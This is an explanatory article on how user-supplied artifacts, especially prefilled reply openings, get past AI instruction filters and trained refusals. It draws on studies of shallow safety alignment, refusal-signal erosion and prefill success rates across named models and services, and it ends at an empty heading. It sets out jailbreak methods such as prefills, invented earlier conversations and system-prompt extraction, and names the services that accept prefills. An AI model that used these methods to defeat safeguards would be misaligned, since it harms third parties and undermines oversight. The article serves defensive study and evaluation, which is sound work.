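# User-supplied images, code, documents and opening words as a way around AI filters on instructions

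## What is a partial artifact, and why can a filter on instructions miss it?

A partial artifact is unfinished content or source material that a user gives a generative model (a system that produces text, code, images or video) to continue, edit or fill in. It may be half a computer program, a photograph, a draft letter or the opening words of the model's own reply. The user normally includes a short instruction on what to do with it.

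A user who writes "finish this" might attach a program that sorts holiday photographs by date or one that locks the files on a stranger's computer and demands payment, each with the last function missing. "Improve this picture" can likewise accompany a dim snapshot of a birthday party or a poster that celebrates a massacre. In both cases, someone who read only the instruction could not tell which request to decline. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of image-editing systems, makes the same observation about a user who uploads a violent picture and asks the system to improve the image quality or mask the violent part. The instruction alone does not show whether either edit is safe.

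### How a model generates

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one accordingly. That token joins the text so far, and the computation runs again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the token at step *t* as

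P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the user's request and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already in the reply. Nothing in the expression records who wrote those earlier tokens. If a person types the first few words of the reply and the model carries on from there, the next step has exactly the same form as if the model had chosen the words itself. Words that someone places at the start of the reply in this way are a *prefill*. A half-written program acts on the model from the other side of the expression, as part of x, but the effect is related: a likely continuation is one that fits what is already there.

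Chat systems add labels to this stream of text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as developer, user or assistant. The application sets the role, and a developer may send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a reference page for programmers, treats such messages as the model's own earlier output.

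Many image generators refine a whole picture over repeated steps instead of building it token by token, but their output depends on what the user supplies in the same way. Yang and colleagues describe an editing system as a function R = S(I, T), where the response R depends on both the input image I and the text instruction T.

### What each safeguard reads

An *input filter* is a classifier that checks the user's input before the model generates anything. Depending on its design, it may receive only the instruction, the instruction and the artifact separately, or both together.

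*Trained refusal* is a behavior of the model itself. Developers train the model on harmful requests until it is likely to refuse them. The model computes its reply from the instruction and the artifact together, so either could in principle trigger a refusal. But training often works by raising the probability of refusal words immediately after a harmful prompt, as Struppek and colleagues describe it, and this ties refusal to the first words of the reply.

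An *output check* reads what the model produces, during or after generation. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, the model rereads its own reply in a fresh context that holds only the reply and an instruction to review it for harm. An output check that also reads the user's input is an *exchange check*.

Large providers combine these layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and OpenAI also analyses the two together to catch malicious edits. The second model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For Sora 2, a video generator, OpenAI runs safety models on prompts and on the output's video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions.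 A filter that reads only instructions is therefore seldom the whole system. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have weaker protection because whoever runs one can switch off the filters around it, leaving mostly the model's trained refusal.

### The kinds of artifact

Artifacts differ in who can supply them, and nearly all have ordinary uses.

| Artifact | Who controls it | Ordinary use |
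|---|---|---|
| Opening words of the reply (prefill) | Anyone who runs an open-weight model; developers, on hosted services that allow it | Holding a reply to a fixed format or language |
| Seed image | Any user of an image or video tool | Retouching a photograph, changing its style, animating it |
| Code | Any user | Completing a function, repairing a fault |
| Document | Any user, by pasting or uploading | Summary, translation, correction |
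| Conversation history | The developer of the application; users of a chat product normally write only their own turns | Resuming a conversation, showing the model examples of good replies |
| Template with blanks | Any user | Forms, standard letters, tables of data |

Working on material that users supply is a large part of what people use these systems for. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that two-thirds of the writing tasks users bring to ChatGPT involve editing, critiquing or translating text they supply, based on usage data from *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. A provider could remove the problem by refusing such work, but that would also remove much of the product.

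### Why the instruction cannot separate the cases

Let x now stand for the instruction alone, a for the artifact and y for the output. The harm is in y, in what the finished program does or the finished picture shows. The model produces y from x and a together. A filter on instructions is a function f(x) that returns either pass or block. Take two requests with the same instruction x and different artifacts, a₁ and a₂, where a₁ leads to a harmless output and a₂ to a harmful one. The filter receives x both times and must return the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. A better classifier does not help, because its input does not include the artifact, which is the only difference between the two requests.

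Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a coding service receives 1,000 requests that all read "finish this file", and that 20 of them would end in a harmful program. If a filter allows this wording, it misses all 20. If it blocks the wording, it stops the 20 but also turns away 980 legitimate requests, or 49 for every harmful one. If it blocks half of the requests at random, it will on average stop 10 of the harmful ones and 490 of the legitimate ones, and changing the share it blocks will not improve that ratio. A provider will therefore usually let the wording through and rely on another layer to catch the 20.

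The same reasoning applies to anything a filter does not read. A filter that receives only the first page of a long document cannot distinguish it from another document with the same first page. Once a filter receives the instruction and the complete artifact, the argument no longer applies, and any remaining failures are errors of judgement, which are fairly common. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, a risk classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful test requests as safe, and those requests went to the model with no defence. The final design dropped the classifier and applied two layers to every request, one of which checks the response.

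To measure how far real systems rely on the artifact, Yang and colleagues paired 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions, so that any difference in treatment between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures. The two commercial editors with active refusals rejected most openly harmful instructions but allowed most neutral instructions on unsafe pictures. They took some account of the picture, but much less than of the words. Yang and colleagues think these safeguards probably descend from systems for a single medium, in which the main threat was a harmful text or a harmful image on its own.

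A filter that checks only the artifact can also block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Some instructions in the same test ask the editor to blur or obscure sensitive content, which should make a violent picture safer, but a filter that rejects every violent upload would block those edits. In other requests, neither part looks harmful on its own. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is pleasant over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. For the hateful memes in their collection, they looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make the meme harmless. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, where guessing scores 50%, a classifier that read only the text was right 62.8% of the time, the best system that read both text and picture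 was right 69.5% of the time, and people were right 84.7% of the time.

The models of 2020 are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from the score for text and picture together. The limit on the text-only classifier still applies. When two memes share a caption and only one is hateful, any classifier that reads only the caption will get one of them wrong. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes safe text paired with an unsafe image from text and an image that are each safe alone but unsafe together. Running one filter on the text and another on the image can catch the first combination but not the second, because neither filter receives anything unsafe.

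*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that for some models no efficient filter on prompts can work, even if it reads the entire prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically conceal a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside, but a filter that must run significantly faster than the model lacks the time to open it. The result depends on the existence of such puzzles and on a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues call contrived. They also describe a setting where filters on the output fail because judging the harm of an answer is computationally hard. The argument about "finish this file" is more modest and needs no cryptography. In that case the filter lacks information,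 which a provider can supply by showing it the artifact.

### Attack success and over-refusal

Tests of these safeguards mostly report two quantities. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that produce harmful output. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that the system declines or blocks. Neither means much without the other. In the invented example, a filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero but also rejects all 980 harmless requests.

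An attack success rate also depends on what counts as success and on how many attempts the attacker gets. Struppek and colleagues have two models grade each reply, and they count a success only if both rate its helpfulness for the harmful purpose at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They try 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, or 115 attempts per request. Their broadest measure counts a request as a success if any of those attempts succeeds, so a rate of 100% means that at least one attempt worked for every request, even if others failed. For a fair comparison, they also send each request 115 times without any prefill.

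Yang and colleagues instead measure whether the editor returned a picture at all. A system that accepts a request may still produce a harmless picture, so their figures don't measure harm. It is also not always clear whether a system should refuse. Brightening a violent photograph arguably creates no new harm, since the photograph already exists, but refusing to enhance a hateful image may keep a better-quality version from spreading. Yang and colleagues count refusals in such cases in the system's favour, but they concede that whether refusing is right depends on the platform and its policy.

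It also helps to know whether the model or the filter stopped a request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a small study of a filter named Jev, sorts 970 requests by whether the model answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the request, or the filter blocked the reply. Because 250 of the requests were harmless, the study also measures over-refusal.

### Hidden instructions from third parties

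Harmful material in a file or picture is also part of a different problem, *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model obeys them while working for a user who doesn't know about them. That user is a victim, or would at least object on learning what the model had done. By contrast, a user who knowingly uploads half-written ransomware gets the result they wanted, and the victim is someone else.

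The 2025 *Model Spec* lists malicious instructions on a website among the ways a third party can mislead the assistant. It puts harmful requests from users under a separate heading, because there helping the user conflicts directly with preventing harm. OpenAI addresses the first danger with a rule that quoted text, images and tool outputs have no authority by default, and that the model should ignore any instructions they contain. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version in October 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged similar to the old one in practice.

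A rule of this kind is a sensible response to injection, since it specifies whose instructions the model should follow. It does not apply to the half-written ransomware, which contains no instructions to the model. The instruction to finish the program comes from the user, whom the model should ordinarily obey, and is objectionable because of what the finished program would do.

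## Why do a few supplied opening words undo a refusal?

A prefill is the easiest of these artifacts to study because the request can stay exactly the same. Many models that refuse a plainly harmful request will go on to answer it if the user asks again with the first few words of a compliant answer already in the model's reply.

Ordinarily a model draws the first token of its reply from P(y₁ | x), where x is the whole request. With a prefill, someone else fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model draws nothing at those positions. Its first free choice is token k + 1. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues,

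yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where the dot stands for any token in the vocabulary and ~ means "drawn from". The model's parameters and the request are the same as before. The number k can be very small, three or four for a short phrase of agreement, though Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, also test prefills of 500 tokens, a good part of a finished answer.

Suppose that a model has learned to refuse mainly by changing how its replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, show why this can look like complete protection. The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

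P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

The first factor is the chance that the model begins the harmful reply, and the second is the chance that it continues after beginning. Training can bring their product close to zero by reducing only the first. In an invented example, a model that begins a harmful reply half the time, and finishes nine in ten of those it begins, produces one in 45% of cases. If training cuts only the first factor, to one in a thousand, the figure drops to 0.09%. A tester who lets the model write its own opening will then almost never see a harmful reply. A prefill supplies h₁, so the first factor no longer applies and the model completes the harmful reply nine times in ten.

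### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues call safety training *shallow safety alignment* when it changes a model's behavior mainly over its first few output tokens. They looked for it by comparing aligned (safety-trained) models with the base models they were built from, which have learned only to predict text.

The aligned models began their refusals in very similar ways. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a small Gemma model from Google opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then put refusal openings like these at the start of the base models' replies. This cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People who begin by declining seldom go on to help,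 and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training could therefore get most of its measured effect by teaching a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

To find out whether it had, they measured how far the aligned and base models differ at each position. They took a set of harmful answers to the same instructions, gave both models each answer up to a certain token, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next one. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

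D = Σᵥ P_aligned(v) log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they move apart. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. A little way into a harmful answer, safety training had left the model's predictions largely as they were.

The models' behavior fits this measurement. When Qi and colleagues began Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output for 42.1% of the instructions, compared with almost none without a prefill. Ten tokens raised this to 51.5% and forty to 57.0%, so the first five had most of the effect. These models are old, but current open-weight models are no safer against prefills.

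The same weakness lets retraining quickly overwrite an aligned model's protection, which depends on the first few tokens of a reply. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for those first few tokens.

This evidence comes from particular models and training methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that such results do not establish that training after the base stage affects only style. How far into a reply the effect of safety training extends also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position of a reply. The average between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 for a standard method and 9.0 for one that trained in stages.

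### Why training settles at the start

Safety training unintentionally protects only the first few words of a reply, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the examples that models learn from. In supervised training, a model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't naturally write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then breaks off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training has almost no chance to penalise it for continuing one.

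Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes a model most where its predictions have room to improve. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so training on those later tokens changes it little. Lyu and colleagues show that if the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of the matrix that relates its output probabilities to its internal scores is below 2ε. The training signal from that position shrinks with ε, and the early tokens receive nearly all of the change.

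The proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of the next token, which real models are not. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. They take this as support for a weaker version of the assumption. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, proving that the training signal concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes after them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that this concentration arises in supervised training, reinforcement learning and preference training, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction.

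If the underlying cause is the model's tendency to continue text, a reply should also be vulnerable after its opening words. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. They used a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with extra training on ordinary refusals. A 25-token passage led to harmful output in 76.6% of cases when it interrupted a refusal and in 75.3% when it opened the reply, so having already begun a correct refusal made no difference. "Shallow" therefore describes where training had its effect but does not fully explain the failure. The model tends to continue whatever text comes before, and standard training teaches it very little about stopping partway.

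### The request still registers as harmful

One possible explanation is that a friendly opening keeps the model from recognizing the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined this in four small open-weight models, using a three-word affirmative prefill.

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, for each token at each layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. Kwon took harmful requests from a collection named AdvBench and trained a probe to distinguish them from harmless ones, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe gives a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the hidden state resembles those of harmful requests.

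| Model | Refusal without prefill | Refusal with prefill | Probe score, harmful requests it complied with | Probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prefill turned 97 of 100 refusals into compliance. The requests it complied with had an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without a prefill. Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method can count an evasive reply as a harmful one, so Kwon also checked a sample of 50 outputs. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 had harmful content.

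Part of this result was inevitable, as Kwon acknowledges. In these models, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the request, so it cannot change any of the numbers the probe uses. The experiment does show that the harm signal on these requests is strong to begin with, so a weak signal does not explain why the models comply.

Nearly every request succeeded after the stronger opening, which left little variation to explain. A weaker opening made a better test because the model still refused 41 of 70 requests. In that test, the harm score helped predict refusal. When each refused request was paired with each one the model complied with, the refused request had the higher score in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Kwon interprets this to mean that the stronger opening overrides the harm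 signal.

*HARC* (2026) suggests how a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. It describes harmfulness and refusal as two *directions* in the hidden state, meaning patterns that can each be stronger or weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are closely linked in the middle layers and most separate in the late ones, so an input can activate one without the other.

### Where a correction brings refusal back

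Kwon then looked for where in the reply refusal could be recovered, using *activation patching*, which means altering the model's hidden state during generation and recording how the output changes. Kwon added the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at chosen positions in a 22-token window covering the prefill and the first 18 generated tokens.

Adding the harm signal over the first half of the window raised refusal from 3% to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half raised refusal to only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the opening position alone raised it to 9%. In a follow-up, adding the signal to the generated tokens but not to the prefill restored at most 3%. The signal has to be added to the supplied words themselves and then continue for a few tokens. Timing may explain some of the gap between the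 halves, since a compliant sentence is already under way by the second half.

Any large disturbance might make a model refuse again, so an experiment like this needs a *control*, a matching intervention without the element being tested. One of Kwon's interventions replaced the whole hidden state at the start of the reply with an average one from harmful requests. This restored refusal to 100%, but it failed its control because an average one from harmless requests did the same. The evidence for the harm direction was stronger. At one fixed setting, it restored refusal to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, although the best random direction reached 60%.

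Kwon restored refusal even more often with a richer signal, the difference between the model's state when refusing and its state when complying, added during the first half of the reply. The refusal rate rose to 74% on requests that had not been used to record the difference, while a random change of equal size restored no refusals. The model can evidently still refuse after a prefill if something moves it back into a refusing state early enough.

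### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard?

These results leave open whether the prefill suppresses a mechanism that safety training built or the model simply continues the supplied words as it would any text. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from drawing on the prefill through *attention*, the part of the computation that lets a model use earlier tokens. On the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusal was 1% and the share with harmful content was 50%.

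The base version of the same model has had no safety training, so it has no safeguard to suppress. The same block still cut its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a base model with seven billion parameters, the block cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, and the control cut it only to 66%. Models without a refusal mechanism therefore depend on the supplied words in much the same way, which suggests that a prefill works mostly through ordinary continuation.

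Safety training does have some effect. When the block took probability away from the compliant continuation, about 24% of it went to words that begin a refusal in the safety-trained model, compared with about 3% in the base model. Kwon could not determine whether this comes from a suppressed safeguard becoming active again or from a tendency to refuse when no other continuation fits.

The block is also a limited test, because it cannot affect the first generated token, which the model computes from the last word of the prefill. With the block in place, about three-quarters of the replies were still not refusals, so attention in this early window is only one of the ways the prefill works.

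Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, mostly with harmful requests from AdvBench. Larger models showed the basic pattern more weakly. The same prefill cut refusal from 98% to 24% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. On the Qwen model, blocking attention reduced harmful content, as it had on the smaller models, but did not restore refusals. How far these results hold for the largest models is unknown.

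### How the refusal signal fades

Kwon's probe takes a single reading, before the reply starts. Yang, Zhao and Li tracked the signals into the reply. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into words from the model's vocabulary, and scored each position for refusal words such as "sorry" and "unable" and for harm words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of zero is the average for harmless conversations, and one unit is one standard deviation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared 383 prefill attacks that succeeded with 189 that failed.

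| Signal | Attack outcome | First supplied token | Last supplied token | Average over generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the successful attacks, the refusal signal lost about half its strength over the prefill and then fell close to its level in a harmless conversation. The harmfulness signal fell much less. Yang, Zhao and Li call this pattern *refusal-state erosion*.

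It agrees with Kwon's account on the main point that the model still registers harm while it complies. But the signal of harm is "intact" only in the prompt. In successful attacks, the harmfulness score fell from 3.80 at the label that opens the assistant's turn, just before the prefill, to 1.55 at the first supplied token.

The words at each position may account for some of this decline. Kwon tracked a similar quantity and found that it fell from 2.80 to 0.22 under the prefill. A cheerful opening on an unrelated subject lowered it further, to −0.82, so Kwon stopped treating the fall as a measure of lost refusal. This problem does not affect the gap between successful and failed attacks at the last supplied token, because Yang, Zhao and Li used the same prefill for every request. But it weakens the comparison over generated text, where a failed attack often contains a refusal, and a refusal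 scores high for refusal words.

A model can still retain information that a reply is harmful when the signal in the reply's own words is faint. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the assistant label partway through harmful replies and found that the hidden state at that label separated harmful from harmless text far better than the generated words did. The separation improved as the harmful text grew longer.

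Adding the faded refusal signal back stopped most of the attacks that Yang, Zhao and Li tried, so the signal evidently has some influence on the model's behavior. They tested only models with safety training, so their experiments cannot show whether the fading is specific to that training. The fading may be the same thing as Kwon's ordinary continuation, in which the next word is less likely to be "sorry" when more of a willing answer is already in place.

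### Why a monitor on the prompt is unaffected

A prefill cannot alter the hidden states of the request, so it cannot hide the request from a monitor that reads those states. It also cannot hide the request from a separate input filter that reads it as text. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the prefill test and none of the everyday harmless ones. Kwon points out that this result shows only the probe's usual accuracy at telling the two apart, since the prefill doesn't change the probe's input.

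That accuracy did not carry over well to other wording. The probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but harmful requests from XSTest, a collection with different phrasing, averaged only 0.49. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless requests, which are written to sound dangerous. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the probe caught more of the harmful requests but flagged 64% of the harmless ones.

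Attacks that rewrite the request, by contrast, change the monitor's input. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that, in most of the models it examined, the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction was much weaker when such attacks succeeded.

A monitor on the prompt also depends on the request itself being harmful, as it was in all of Kwon's prefill tests. If the request is bland and only the supplied opening is harmful, the monitor has nothing harmful to detect, like a filter that receives "finish this file" without the file. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, where prefilling is easiest, can also leave the monitor out.

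## How well does prefilling work today, and what have providers closed?

Prefills still work against nearly all the recent open-weight models that researchers have tested. They appear to succeed less often against models on commercial services, several of which now reject them outright.

### Open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published what they describe as the largest study of prefill attacks so far. They ran their 115 prefills per request (23 kinds, each in five variants) across 50 model settings, counting runs with and without a prefill. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

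The two models that graded the replies received the request and the generated text but not the prefill. Some prefills contain harmful wording, which could have made a harmless continuation look like a success if the graders had received it too.

In the study, the most effective single kind of prefill, with five attempts per request, succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With all 115 attempts together, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every large model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, for which the rates were about 32% with the best single kind and 75% with all the attempts.

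Prefilling accounts for only part of these figures. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests when the testers asked 115 times without a prefill, so its trained refusal was already weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a prefill, so their results are better evidence of what prefilling adds.

The choice of prefill also made a large difference. Across six large models, the most effective kind succeeded on 73.7% of requests on average, while a general phrase of agreement succeeded on only 19.6%. A developer who tests a model with one simple phrase could therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

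Within most model families, the success rate for all attempts together was similar at every model size, and in one family of Qwen3 reasoning models it rose with size. Struppek and colleagues infer that vulnerability depends more on training data and safety training than on the number of parameters.

### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and anyone running an open-weight model can prefill either part. When prefills in the reasoning succeeded with DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful content usually appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained well-organized instructions or code. This scoring is fair for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning, but on a service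 that hides the reasoning, a user would see only the refusal.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted better. Prefills in its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, even counting all the attempts together. The model usually noted why the request was not allowed and then refused. But when the testers made it answer without reasoning first, prefills succeeded on at least 99% of requests.

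Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. The model normally scored 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but almost every kind of prefill lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The loss may matter less for harmful requests that mainly call for factual knowledge. A prefill written specifically for this model succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

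Qwen3-Next Thinking was also more vulnerable to a prefill written for it, which raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%. One further change raised it to 83.8%. Reasoning therefore gives a model some protection against general-purpose prefills, but much less against an attacker who has studied how that model reasons.

These rates measure how helpful a reply looked to the graders. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the instructions were correct, though they expect most were, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. When they read a sample themselves, they found a few grading errors in both directions. Most of the requests asked for general information, so the results may not apply to highly technical ones.

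### Hosted models

Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, published a test in April 2026 with much lower figures. It covered models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on commercial services, and some open-weight models. Do tried 14 variants of the attack, aiming either to obtain malicious code or to make the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it in advance. Do made 420 attempts on each model.

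Seven models accepted the prefill, and it worked at least twice on each. The first two columns of figures below are Do's results. The last two are calculated from those results by a simple method explained under the next heading.

| Model | Successes in 420 attempts | Rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts, if independent | At least one success in 115 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
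| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 15.7% | 57% | over 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35 | 8.3% | 35% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 3.3% | 16% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | 3.1% | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1.4% | 7% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 3 | 0.7% | 4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 0.5% | 2% | 42% |

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. The test description gives 420 attempts, but 14 variants with 30 prompts for each of two aims would make 840. Do also counts 11 models in the text but lists only ten in the results, including three whose services blocked the prefill. All the models that accepted the prefill are now old.

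It is also hard to tell how much the prefill itself contributed. Most of the successful attacks combined it with an invented earlier conversation in which the model had already agreed to cooperate. Unlike Struppek and colleagues, Do gives no baseline success rate for the same requests without a prefill.

### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the gap may come from how each study counts. Do divides successes by attempts. Struppek and colleagues count requests that succeeded at least once in up to 115 attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

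1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate per attempt is 15.7%. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.843⁵, or about 43%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%. For Qwen3-32B, a success rate of 3.3% per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 115 attempts. A low figure in one study and a figure near 100% in the other could therefore describe similar behavior.

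But real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered the same 15.7% of requests and no others. Its rate per attempt would still be 15.7%, but five attempts would succeed on no more requests than one. If half of the requests had a 31.4% chance each and the other half had none, five attempts would succeed on about 42% of them. When someone repeats the same method, differences between requests can only lower the result below 57%. Switching between methods that work on different requests can raise it above 57%.

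Tests of a different attack give an idea of how large this effect can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test of prompt injection in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Against Mythos 5 without additional safeguards, 0.45% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes were in 8 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 24 scenarios would have had at least one success.

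Outside filters may also explain part of the gap. A commercial service can check the input and the output separately, whereas the models that Struppek and colleagues ran had only their trained refusal. Do's experiments did not measure what each layer stopped. Filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Qwen3-32B's rate was only 3.3% on a self-hosted server, which would normally lack a commercial provider's filters.

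The two studies also tested different requests. A model may be more or less willing to reveal its system prompt than to explain a chemical weapon, and testers judge success differently in each case. Do also cites an experiment by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis in which simple prefills reached success rates of about 95% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 77% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the requests, prefills and scoring differ so much, the rates don't support a ranking of hosted models against open-weight ones. They do show that a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection when the service allows many attempts.

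### Closing the channel

A provider can block ordinary prefills without changing the model. A request normally ends with a user message, but one with a prefill ends with an assistant message for the model to continue. The service can check the role of the last message and, if it is the assistant's, return an error without sending the request to the model.

Anthropic had documented prefilling as a useful technique for developers. It withdrew the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to its developer release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026). The entry gives no reason. Do describes the change as a complete removal across the Claude 4.6 models.

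OpenAI has said more about its reasons. When a developer asked for prefilling on its community forum, an OpenAI engineer replied that the company had no plans to allow it because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". The engineer expressed regret, since prefilling is so useful for controlling replies.

Do found the following arrangements in April 2026.

| Service | Treatment of prefills |
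|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejected for Claude 4.6 models, accepted for earlier ones |
| OpenAI | Rejected |
| Amazon Bedrock | Rejected for the DeepSeek and Llama models in the test |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, rejected for Claude 4.6 Opus |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Accepted, through a proxy |
| Self-hosted servers (Ollama, vLLM, TGI) | Accepted unless the administrator adds a check |

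The same model can therefore be open to prefills on one service and closed to them on another. OpenAI rejected prefills on its own service, but Azure accepted them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most vulnerable models in the study by Struppek and colleagues, but all 420 attacks on it through Bedrock failed because Bedrock rejected them. Do recommends that companies test for prefilling even if their current service blocks it, since a change of provider or settings could allow it again.

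### What developers lost

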